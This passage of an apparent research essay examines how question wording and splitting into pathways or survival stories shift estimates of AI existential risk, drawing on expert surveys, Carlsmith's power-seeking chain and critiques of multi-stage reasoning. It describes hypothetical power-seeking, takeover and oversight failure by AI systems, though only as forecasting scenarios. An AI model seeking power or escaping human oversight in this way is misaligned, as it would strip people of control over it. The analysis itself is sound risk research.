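Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. According to Aird's (2020) database, the participants' median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 19%. The medians for individual causes included 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for nanotechnology weapons, 2% for the biggest engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear wars and 0.5% for the biggest nanotechnology accident. The medians for natural pandemics and nuclear terrorism were both below 0.1%.

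Those seven causes add up to 13.6%, but they don't form a partition. The survey also asked about all wars together, which includes nuclear wars and presumably any war fought with nanotechnology weapons. Adding that answer to the others would count those wars twice, while leaving it out omits conventional wars. The pandemic questions covered only the biggest pandemic of each kind. The figures are also medians, so the gap between 13.6% and 19% is very weak evidence about whether participants were consistent.

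The estimates in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* all come from one person, so they avoid the problem with medians. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, or 17%. In Aird's database, Ord's figures are about 10% for unaligned AI, 3% for engineered pandemics, 2% for other risks from human activity and 0.1% each for nuclear war and climate change, with natural risks far lower. These add up to a little over 15%, and a further row for unforeseen risks brings the total above one in six.

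Calling that subadditive would be a mistake. Ord writes most of the risks as fractions such as one in ten or one in thirty and says they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. If Ord's actual estimate for AI were 8%, "one in ten" would still be a fair description, and the rounding would have added 2 percentage points to the sum. Ord also wrote the total and the parts for the same table, which is a good way to produce sensible numbers but a poor test of what Ord would have said if asked for the total and the parts on different days.

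In 2023, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a breakdown of AI risk that builds the total from the parts, so readers can't use it to check whether Christiano's packed estimate would have been lower. In 2019, Christiano had estimated that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and warned, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." Such variation is close to what the noise model assumes, and it means that a gap of a few points between one person's packed and split estimates might not reappear if the interviewer repeated both questions.

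The forecasting group Samotsvety published a much longer list in 2024. Seven of its forecasters estimated the chance that each calamity on it would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. The largest figures were 23% for war, 22% for a natural pandemic, 21% for "the unexpected", 12% for a third world war and 10% for AI. The full list adds up to about 98%, but the group gave no overall figure to compare with that.

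The rows overlap, so their 98% total should not be read as the chance of a disaster. A third world war and an American civil war each have their own row, but both also count as wars. Without those two rows, the total is 85%. The group also decided that an event should count in every row it fits, so an AI-designed biological weapon used in a world war would count three times.

If the remaining risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 61%. Whether the risks were independent made little difference when each scenario had a probability of a few per cent, but it matters a lot here because several rows are above 20%. Two independent risks of 20% each happen together 4% of the time, compared with 0.04% for two independent risks of 2% each.

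The forecasters did not all read the AI row the same way. One put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%. They gave a 70% chance of a million deaths in a year if it arrived, counting wars fought with AI, and 20% if it didn't, which makes 40% overall. Another comment on the list expresses doubt about whether wars caused by AI belonged in the row.

Samotsvety combined most of its forecasts by converting them to odds and taking the geometric mean, which gives very low answers more influence than an ordinary mean does. For AI, the six individual answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Their ordinary mean is 17.3%, but the group's method gives 9.7%. Like medians, estimates for separate scenarios combined this way may not add up to the combined estimate for the whole, even if each forecaster's own estimates do.

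The catch-all is unusually large. The mechanics in the fault-tree experiment assigned too little probability to "all other problems", but these forecasters ranked unexpected causes among the three most likely sources of disaster. At least one of them estimated the chance of a surprise by adding up the listed rows and choosing a somewhat lower number, so any overestimate in those rows would have raised the catch-all too. The catch-all also had the highest median in the 2020 survey of AI researchers, so people who study unprecedented risks professionally may be better than mechanics at remembering that their list is incomplete.

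### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Metaculus users have forecast what share of global catastrophes would be due to each of several causes, including AI. The shares should total 100% if every catastrophe has exactly one cause. At one point the forecasts were:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| AI | 34% |
| Nuclear war | 30% |
| Biotechnology | 27% |
| Other risks | 21% |
| Natural pandemics | 11% |
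| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% |
| Nanotechnology | 3% |
| Total | 132% |

In 2018, Tamay opened the question *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, and users recently put the chance at 35%. The shares of this risk assigned to seven causes total more than 100%, so multiplying each share by 35% would make the causes appear to add up to 46%. This is one of the few published sets of figures that resembles the laboratory pattern.

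A modest bias towards 50% would be enough to raise a total of 100% to 132%. Answering 50% to each of seven separate yes-or-no questions would give a total of 350%, so moving each answer about 13% of the way from the forecaster's belief towards 50% would add about 32 percentage points.

However, different people answered each question. At a more recent count, the AI question had 468 forecasters, the nuclear war question had 272, and the "other risks" question, which opened three years after the rest, had only 33 (Metaculus). People may be more likely to answer the question about the danger they consider greatest, so each group could give its own subject a high share without any one person being inconsistent. A catastrophe with two causes, such as a nuclear war started by an AI failure, might also count under both questions.

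The excess over 100% may not have lasted. Later forecasts, taken at slightly different times, were 25% for AI, 22% for nuclear war, 20.6% for other risks, 10% for climate change, 9% for natural pandemics and 3% for nanotechnology. These total 89.6% without biotechnology. Including it would bring the total to about 100% if its forecast had fallen from 27% to about 10%, or to about 117% if it had stayed the same.

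A reader of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a summary of these forecasts by the person who created the questions, mistook a calculated total for a forecast. The individual risks added up to about 14%, and the reader believed that Metaculus also put the total risk at about 14%. In the comments, the reader asked whether forecasters therefore saw little room for a catastrophe from an unknown source. The reply explained that the summary had only added up the individual risks. The forecast on the separate question about any catastrophe was higher than 14%.

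Different people answered the two questions, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the forecasters left room for unknown risks. Another commenter added that the individual risks could overlap, since more than one catastrophe could happen by 2100.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The most promising recent data come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance by 2100 at 10% for AI and 15% for any cause.

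The institute then compared each respondent's own answers, which nobody seems to have done for the 2022 tournament. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in a scenario with slow progress.

AI is the only cause for which the institute reports a separate probability. An analyst can check whether anyone gave AI a higher probability than all causes together, which would be an error, but can't check whether the parts add up. A question about catastrophes that AI did not cause would have completed the split. The sum might still not reveal much, since noise adds less to it when there are only two parts. Some respondents might also find the question hard to answer, because those who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine.

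*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite problem. It publishes estimates for 24 separate AI risks but none for all of them combined. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated how much harm each risk would cause over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy.

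Assuming governments and companies carry on as they are, the average estimates for catastrophic harm were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the centralisation of power and 16.6% for competition between developers. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) puts false information at 12.8%. Another 13 risks were each at 10% or more. These 18 risks add up to about 220% or more, not counting the other six.

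Saeri and colleagues report means, so the total can't be explained by adding medians, but overlap between the risks can explain much of it. They point out that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition between developers is also more a cause of other disasters than a separate kind. Depending on how much the risks overlap, the chance of at least one occurring could be from 21.5% to 100%. If the 18 risks were independent, with the 13 smaller ones at exactly 10%, that chance would be about 91%.

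The same experts might not have said 91% if someone had simply asked them about an AI catastrophe by 2030. Estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply a much lower chance, roughly 16% by 2031. The panel's median was 62% for an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the panel put the chance that it comes by 2031 at one in four.

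One group of experts put about 16% on *any* major AI-driven event, with a threshold of only 50 deaths, while another, in a Delphi study, put 21.5% on catastrophic harm from a single item out of 24. This is probably the most striking mismatch between packed and split figures in the recent surveys, but it isn't an additivity ratio, because the panels had different members and the 16% comes from multiplying medians. The Delphi study also counted intangible harms, which might build up gradually without any single event that the first panel would have recognised as AI-driven.

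The layout of the Delphi survey may have contributed too. For each risk, experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so an even spread would put 20% on catastrophic harm. If an expert thought a risk had no chance of causing a catastrophe, but her answer drifted a quarter of the way towards an even spread, she would still put 5% on catastrophic harm. Across all 24 risks, that would add 120 percentage points to a sum that should be zero. Such drift would fit the study's odd finding that the probability of catastrophic harm stayed above 5% for all 24 risks, even in a scenario where people take sensible precautions. But the experts may simply have believed those figures, since $100 billion is a low threshold for damage to the world economy.

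Other recent surveys have no split by scenario. Organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security asked 59 attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and the median answer was 25%. They also asked which risks deserved more resources, but not how likely each one was.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the general question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%. Each model also chose the most likely main cause from a list of four, and 88% of the answers were loss of control over AI.

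That figure is a share of answers, not of the risk. If every model thought that loss of control made up 40% of the risk and the other causes 20% each, 100% of answers would name loss of control. Kauk's estimate of 10% isn't quite a packed estimate, because the list of causes, with a definition and examples for each, was in the same prompt as the question about the overall risk, so the models had it before they answered. Leaving the list out for half of the models would have shown whether it affected their estimates.

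### When one pathway gets more than the whole

The research group AI Impacts has asked about extinction in two ways in its large surveys of AI researchers. Some researchers answered a general question about the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment. Others gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause these outcomes, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. But in the 2022 survey, the median was 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about losing control. The 2023 survey also produced a higher figure for losing control than for the general question.

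These are the closest published figures to an experiment on the wording of an AI question. Two groups of AI researchers in the same survey answered questions that were almost identical, except that one named a pathway. A single part received a higher estimate than the whole, which is more extreme than parts adding up to more than the whole. Support theory allows for this, because its inequalities don't require the whole to have at least as much support as each part. If "AI advances" brought nothing particular to mind while "inability to control" suggested a vivid and familiar story, the narrower outcome could easily have seemed more likely.

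However, the doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the evidence. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. If 52% of one group and 48% of the other answered 5% or less, the medians could be 5% and 10%, even though those shares differed by only four percentage points.

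## Splitting survival, and splitting catastrophe into steps

Every split so far has divided up the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A researcher could instead list the ways humanity might avoid one, and support theory predicts that this would lower estimates of the risk. "No catastrophe" is also a packed description, which includes futures in which AI progress stalls, governments ban dangerous research or engineers learn to build safe systems. Someone who hears only the word "catastrophe" may give these futures too little thought.

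In the earlier example, "an AI catastrophe" had support 5 and "no catastrophe" had support 90, for a packed estimate of 5.3%. Suppose that naming several ways to survive raises the support for "no catastrophe" by a third, to 120. The estimate for catastrophe then falls to 5/125, or 4%. Koehler and colleagues saw a similar drop when they named the rival college majors. Naming the five pathways to catastrophe instead raised the estimate to 8.2%, so two interviewers could get answers from the same person that differ by a factor of two.

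The ways to survive would have to be reasonably convincing. In the experiment about children and pets, unusual examples lowered people's estimates, so asking about survival "because aliens step in, or for some other reason" might make survival seem less likely.

### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) is the best-developed attempt to split survival. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The paper describes two ways for each premise to fail, and a difficulty with each of the four.

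| Survival story | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI keeps improving, and attracts a lot of money and talent |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | The whole world would have to agree, though everyone wants the benefits |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | AI systems and humans may compete for resources, and humans plan to control the AI systems |
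| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that aim to destroy humanity | Safety measures would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time |

Their definition of destruction includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. They also look a few thousand years ahead, so their results aren't directly comparable with estimates for 2100.

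To calculate the probability of doom, a forecaster estimates how likely each story is to fail, assuming that the ones before it have failed, and multiplies the four answers:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given that) × P(no alignment, given both) × P(no oversight, given all three)

Someone who gives each survival story a 50% chance gets a 6.25% risk of catastrophe. Giving each story a 10% chance raises the risk to about 66%, and giving each 90% lowers it to 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that nobody should be confident enough to give each story 90%, and that the risk is at least 5%. They point out that if the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us, alignment and oversight would need to work at least 75% of the time in the remaining futures to keep the risk below 5%.

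Small differences in the answers have large effects because they multiply. The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the optimist's. (The paper describes this as a difference in their chances of survival, but those are 34% and 99.99%, a factor of about 3.)

The number of stories matters just as much for someone who has no strong views and answers 50% every time. If the philosophers had treated the two plateaus as one story, her estimate would have been 12.5%, and with a fifth story it would have been 3.1%. We can work out the number of stories from her estimate, but we learn very little about AI.

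The philosophers also want the list to push sceptics to explain how humanity will survive, instead of only criticising the case for doom. A forecaster who reads their paper sees a list of ways to survive, with an argument against each. The list might make survival seem more likely, but the arguments might make it seem less likely, so support theory can't predict the overall effect on her estimate.

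### What the four stories leave out

Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, replies that the method may overestimate the risk because it misses some ways to survive. In Dung's example, many superhuman AI systems exist, some or all with goals that conflict with ours, and none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues count such cases as a kind of oversight. But humans aren't detecting or disabling anything here, so a forecaster estimating the chance of "oversight" may not think of it.

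If rivalry between AI systems would save humanity in a fifth of the futures where the four stories fail, the estimate should fall from 6.25% to 5%.

Dung argues that a catch-all for "other survival stories", which the philosophers suggest, wouldn't solve this, because a scenario can affect the estimate only if the forecaster has considered it. That fits the fault-tree experiments, where forgetting was the main problem. Dung goes further and says that nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have no concrete idea of. This seems too strong, since the Samotsvety forecasters put 21% on "the unexpected", and a rough allowance for them is probably better than none.

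Dung concludes that splitting survival gives an upper bound on the risk, because some ways to survive will be missing, while splitting catastrophe gives a lower bound, because some ways to fail will be missing. Using both would give a range. If the lower bound were higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate would be wrong.

These bounds hold only if the forecaster estimates the listed items correctly. Someone who is far too optimistic about alignment can underestimate the risk no matter how many ways to survive the list leaves out.

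In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh gives another reason to doubt the upper bound. The calculation assumes that humanity is safe once any one story comes true. That makes sense if the danger is a sudden takeover by a very powerful system. But a technical plateau would not necessarily prevent the gradual collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, which ordinary AI systems could cause if enough institutions relied on them.

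With 50% for each story, humanity survives in 93.75% of futures. If 5% of those futures ended in gradual collapse anyway, the total risk would be about 10.9% instead of 6.25%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, also thinks that 6.25% is too low for a forecaster with no strong views, because the layers of protection depend on each other. Some methods of oversight use AI to watch AI, so they fail if alignment fails. Grossi divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives them equal chances. This cuts the probability that oversight works when alignment has failed from 50% to 25%, and raises the risk to 9.4%. Separating out a third kind of oversight, which depends on a ban, raises it to 10.4%.

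The layers do depend on each other, but the formula already accounts for this by using the chance that oversight fails *given* that alignment has failed. A forecaster who answered 50% with that in mind has nothing to correct. The exact figures also depend on Grossi's choice to divide oversight into two or three equally likely kinds, much as the equal-shares account would predict.

Grossi is more sceptical than Dung about giving the catch-all a number. Suppose the forecaster adds "other survival stories" to the list and gives it a 50% chance of success. Her probability of doom halves to 3.1%. If she then learns that the catch-all contains four separate stories and gives each of them 50%, her probability of doom drops to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that we probably can't give either the catch-all or doom a specific number or even a range. That conclusion goes too far for the same reason as before,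 but the example does show that "50% because I have no idea" is a bad way to fill in a catch-all.

Grossi also worries that attempting one kind of protection can damage another. After an alarming accident, governments might try to ban powerful AI, and research would lose its funding. If AI then became powerful anyway, mostly by improving itself, people would understand it less well and find it harder to oversee. In principle, the forecaster can allow for this when she estimates the chance that oversight works "given that the ban failed". But she has to remember that a failed ban differs from no attempt at one, which the wording doesn't make obvious.

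### Why pathways add and steps multiply

The probabilities of separate pathways add, because any one of them is enough for a catastrophe. In the survival-story calculation, all four protections have to fail, so the probabilities multiply. If someone adds an item and leaves the other answers alone, another pathway can only raise the total, while another required step can only lower the product.

Each step in a chain leading to catastrophe is also a chance to avoid it, because the chain breaks if any step fails. Cappelen and colleagues note that negating any premise in an earlier argument by Dung gives a survival story.

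The best-known chain of this kind is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that also make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones were true:

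| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
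| This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%, then wrote in a May 2022 note that the estimate had risen to more than 10%, giving only the new total. Raising the two 40% figures to 57% would be enough to double the product, so the increase wouldn't have required a dramatic change of mind about any one premise. A reader who is certain that such systems will exist by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100% and get 7.9%.

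The original figure was unstable. Carlsmith reported that low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and that the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations were salient.

### Carlsmith's warnings about the method

Carlsmith acknowledged several ways a chain like this can mislead. It is hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so people may treat the premises as less connected than they are. People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each extra premise lowers the final estimate.

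The 5% figure is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. Neither the 5% nor this addition covers people misusing AI, or other catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power.

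To check whether the number of steps mattered, Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Two more versions, one with three premises and one with six, gave the chance that each step would *not* happen. Both led to about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith deliberately made the answers consistent and acknowledged being used to thinking in terms of the six premises. To learn how much the number of steps matters, researchers would need answers from people who hadn't seen the longer version.

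Carlsmith points out that a forecaster who skips the steps and estimates the probability of catastrophe directly may also go wrong, by not noticing how many things have to happen first.

### The "multiple-stage fallacy"

Some critics think the whole approach is a mistake. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, for an overall chance of about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

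Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, blames three errors for results like this. People don't adjust enough for the earlier stages having succeeded, they forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome, and they tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale. Enough stages can make any outcome look unlikely, including one that later happens.

The first error can be very large. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a candidate is popular, with a 90% chance of passing each of six stages, and a 50% chance that he is unpopular, with a 10% chance of passing each. Before the race, each stage on its own has a 50% chance. Multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the correct answer is:

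0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 26.6%

If the candidate passes the first stage, he is probably popular, so his chance of passing the second rises to 82%. After four successes, the forecaster should give him an 81% chance of passing the last two. Multiplying gives her the right answer as long as she updates at every step. The same could happen with AI. If power-seeking systems did cause a trillion dollars of damage, that would suggest that people are worse at controlling AI than Carlsmith expected in 2021, and would make the next premise more likely.

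One nomination can't show that 2% was a bad forecast, since unlikely things happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry on the same argument, accepts that a low figure might have been reasonable in advance. The more serious problem was that the forecast implied only a 25% chance of nomination after four successes.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death could one day be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replies that every probability in the estimate assumed the earlier steps had gone well, and that no alternative route was plausible enough to include. Kaufman agrees that it is hard to imagine a series of surprises properly and counts this as a reason to trust such estimates less.

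Catch-all steps can distort a chain. In an early version of the cryonics estimate, Kaufman included so many "other" ways to fail that they alone added up to a 75% chance of failure. Kaufman fixed this in a later version, but Yudkowsky still considered that version an "unpacking" trick. People tend to give a single catch-all too little probability, but several catch-alls with modest probabilities can easily add up to too much.

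Kaufman defends the general method by pointing out that businesses often estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get past each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the final figure. Businesses have data on those stages, but nobody has such data for AI takeovers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quotes a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used this method all the time. Another commenter complains that the name "fallacy" blurs the difference between breaking a problem into stages and making mistakes while doing so.

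That complaint seems right. The multiplication rule is part of ordinary probability, and all three errors Yudkowsky describes are mistakes in the numbers or in the choice of steps. A critic should therefore say which probability is wrong or which route is missing.

### A ceiling of 90%

The tendency to avoid high probabilities is the easiest of the three errors to quantify. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten steps, and a forecaster who thought carefully would give each step a 98% chance if the earlier ones had happened. The probability of catastrophe would then be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. But if she answers 90% for every step because anything higher sounds overconfident to her, she gets 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

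If the interviewer had combined some of the steps, the same reluctance would have done much less damage:

| Number of steps | Careful answer for each | Answer with a 90% ceiling | Product with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 90% | 35% |
| 5 | 96% | 90% | 59% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 90% | 81% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |

This can push an estimate of catastrophe in either direction. If the ten steps were things that had to go right for humanity to *survive*, the same answers would cut the chance of survival from 82% to 35% and raise the chance of catastrophe from 18% to 65%.

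A ceiling of this kind can't explain Carlsmith's low figure, because five of his six probabilities were 80% or less and the sixth was 95%. A general drift towards the middle doesn't explain it either. If every answer had moved a tenth of the way from his real belief towards 50%, the two answers of 40% would have been too high and the other four too low. These errors mostly cancel, so correcting them would raise the product only from 5.1% to 5.6%. If the figure was too low, missing routes and connections between the premises are more likely reasons.

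A list of pathways can lead to the opposite mistake. The blogger TFD, in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many pathways will make the total far too high. If a forecaster gives ten pathways 3% each when she should give them 1%, her total is 30% instead of 10%. TFD rarely sees anyone do this sum explicitly. More often, people say there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the reader to imagine a large total.

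If so, published calculations may be an unrepresentative sample. One forum post had found only one suitable model of AI risk, Carlsmith's. In a comment on that post, Erik Jenner wondered whether people who see many routes to catastrophe tend not to write down models and multiply probabilities. If he is right, an average of published step-by-step estimates would lean towards people who think many things have to go wrong before a catastrophe.

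### Splitting one person's estimate both ways

The forecaster from earlier gave 9% to an AI catastrophe by 2100, but a total of 15% when the interviewer asked about pathways. On Wednesday he asks her how humanity might avoid a catastrophe by the same date, and tells her to count each future only once, under the first description that fits. She gives 30% to AI never becoming powerful enough, 10% to a ban, 35% to AI systems having safe goals, 15% to people keeping dangerous systems under control and 6% to any other way. These total 96%, which leaves 4% for catastrophe.

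Her answers for catastrophe and survival now add up to 111%. The interviewer would have missed this if he had asked only packed questions. Because he split both outcomes, he can see that she gives each a higher total probability when he spells it out.

Her answers conflict even without the catch-alls. The three named pathways to catastrophe total 13%, and the four named ways to survive total 90%, which leaves at most 10% for catastrophe. This is the clash between bounds that Dung describes. Scenarios missing from the lists can't explain it, because adding them would only raise the combined total. If the pathways don't overlap and she understood both lists to be about the same event, her answers are inconsistent.

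The interviewer can't tell from the clash why her answers conflict, since noise would also raise the totals on both sides. He shouldn't assume that the truth lies halfway between 4% and 15%, or even within that range. The range only shows how much her answer changes with the question.

Listing the pathways to catastrophe raised her estimate by 6 percentage points, and listing the ways to survive lowered it by 5. In terms of odds, though, the ways to survive had the larger effect. They lowered her odds of catastrophe by a factor of 2.4, while the pathways raised them by a factor of 1.8. Support theory works with ratios, so by its measure she had overlooked more on the side of survival.

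Both lists could also move her in the same direction. If the list of ways to survive had raised her estimate to 12%, the most likely explanation would be that she had assumed somebody had a good plan, then found the listed plans unconvincing. The interviewer could ask her, and if she confirmed this, the 12% would be a better guide to her current view than the 9%.

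## How to test whether a gap is bias or disagreement

The forecaster's 9%, 15% and 4% came from interviews on three consecutive days. By Wednesday she had worked through the pathways to catastrophe, so nobody can know what she would have said about survival if she hadn't. A surveyor with several hundred respondents can avoid this problem by giving each version of the question to a different, randomly chosen group. Nobody appears to have done this for AI risk, so this design is a proposal based on experiments on other subjects.

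People disagree about AI, but if they are randomly assigned to large groups, each group will contain about the same mix of optimists and pessimists, and of people who would classify a given disaster as "misuse" or as "war". A clear difference between the groups' averages must then come from the questions.

### Three versions of the question

The proposed test needs at least three groups. The last column shows the results we would expect if packing halved the pathways' support, as in the worked example of support theory.

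| Group | What each respondent estimates | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Packed | The chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 5.3% |
| List | The chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 "through a takeover, misuse, war, gradual collapse or in any other way, including a combination of these" | 8.2% |
| Separate | The chance of each of those five scenarios, one per page, which the surveyor then adds up | 10.4% |

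Dividing the list group's result by the packed group's gives 1.55, which measures implicit subadditivity. Dividing the separate group's total by the list group's result gives 1.28, which measures explicit subadditivity. The two multiply to the overall ratio of 1.98. (The supports in the example rose by factors of 1.6 and 1.25, so ratios of answers are a good approximation when catastrophe seems unlikely, but not an exact one.)

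The list group is worth keeping even when respondents are scarce, because a list of unusual scenarios can lower the estimate, as Sloman and colleagues found with causes of death. Suppose the packed group says 9%, the list group 7% and the separate group 10.5%. Without the list group, the surveyor would see only a ratio of 1.17 between the separate and packed estimates and conclude that wording hardly matters. In fact, listing the scenarios lowered the estimate by 2 points and asking about them separately raised it by 3.5, so the two effects partly cancelled.

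In the closest precedent, *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) gave 32 men trained in search planning a map and an invented case of a missing deer hunter, and asked how likely the hunter was to be inside or outside the marked search area. A random half then judged how likely he was to be in each of five segments of the area. The other half judged the likelihood of five ways he could have left it, the last of which was a catch-all. Their estimates for the five ways totalled 72% on average, although the same planners had just put the chance that he was outside at 19%.

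A ratio of nearly four is suspiciously large. Some planners may have read "the probability that he left near Location A" as assuming that he left, in which case their answers should have totalled about 100%. The totals had a standard deviation of 58 percentage points, as one might expect if planners read the question in different ways. In an AI survey, each scenario question should therefore begin with a reminder that there may be no catastrophe.

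The answer format can also distort the total. Koehler and colleagues had participants circle a number from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. That works for questions about college majors, but someone who gives each of five AI scenarios a 1% chance would have to circle 0% or 5% every time, for a total of 0% or 25% instead of 5%. Karger and colleagues recommend response options that can express very small risks, and practice with probabilities below 1%. The simplest solution is to let people type any number, including "1 in 50,000", after a few practice questions.

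The separate group also has more pages to complete, so more of its members may drop out. If those who drop out are mostly sceptics, the group's average will rise for a reason unrelated to the wording. Giving the other groups some unrelated questions would make the dropout rates more similar.

### A split that carries no information

If the separate group's total is higher, the forecasters may have learned something from the scenarios. A surveyor can split a scenario in a way that has nothing to do with AI to find out how much of the rise happens without any learning.

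The proposed test splits takeover by date. One group estimates the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. Another estimates the chance of a takeover by then on an odd-numbered date, and then on an even-numbered date. A gradual takeover might seem to fall on both kinds of date, so the surveyor has to define the moment of takeover, for example as the first day no government could still shut the systems down. With that definition, the two cases don't overlap and together cover every takeover.

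Splitting the estimate by whether a takeover happens on an odd or even date can't introduce a new pathway or remind respondents of one they had forgotten, because any way for AI systems to take over on the 14th would also work on the 15th. As in the phone-digit study, respondents also can't take the question as a hint about what is likely.

Most splits help people think of cases, but specifying that a takeover happens "on an odd date" does not. *The Bayesian Sampler*, which explains probability judgments by the examples that people call to mind, describes a classic experiment with words in a novel. Participants expected more seven-letter words ending in "ing" than seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, although every such "ing" word also has "n" in sixth place. The "ing" ending helps people think of words.

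This kind of prompting can occur even with familiar subjects. *Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events* reports that people's estimates of how often specific events had happened in their own lives could add up to more than their estimate for the broader category, even when those events covered only part of it. A specific question can jog people's memory of their own past even when it gives them no new information.

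If the odd and even answers add up to more than the single estimate, the excess must come from how people turn their beliefs into numbers. A respondent might picture a takeover, settle on a figure and barely adjust it for the date. Or she might make a random error in two answers instead of one, and the test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

It helps to compare a meaningless split with one that describes different scenarios. Suppose one group gives AI takeover a 6% chance. A second group estimates takeover on odd and even dates separately, and its estimates total 8%. A third does the same for sudden and gradual takeover, and its estimates total 11%. Of the 5 points between the first and third groups, 2 appear even when the split is meaningless. The other 3 depend on what the scenarios describe, so they could come from learning, reminders or more vivid descriptions.

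AI researchers who see the odd-date question followed by the even-date one will probably notice the trick, work out a figure for takeover and give half of it to each. Asking each person about only one kind of date, then doubling the answer, makes the trick less obvious. Doubling is accurate enough because an ordinary year has 186 odd dates and 179 even ones. Some respondents will still halve their figure for takeover. A rise in the total would therefore be strong evidence that people can inflate it without learning anything, but finding no rise would be only weak evidence against this.

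### How many people the test needs

Estimates of AI risk vary so much that a real difference between groups can easily go undetected. When calculating the sample size, it helps to take logarithms of the estimates, which turns ratios into differences. A rise from 2% to 3% then counts the same as a rise from 10% to 15%, because both are 1.5-fold.

For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

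people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / (ln ratio)²

SD is the standard deviation of the log estimates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that if the wording made no difference, the test would wrongly find one 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist. With an SD of 1.5 and a ratio of 1.5, whose natural logarithm is 0.405:

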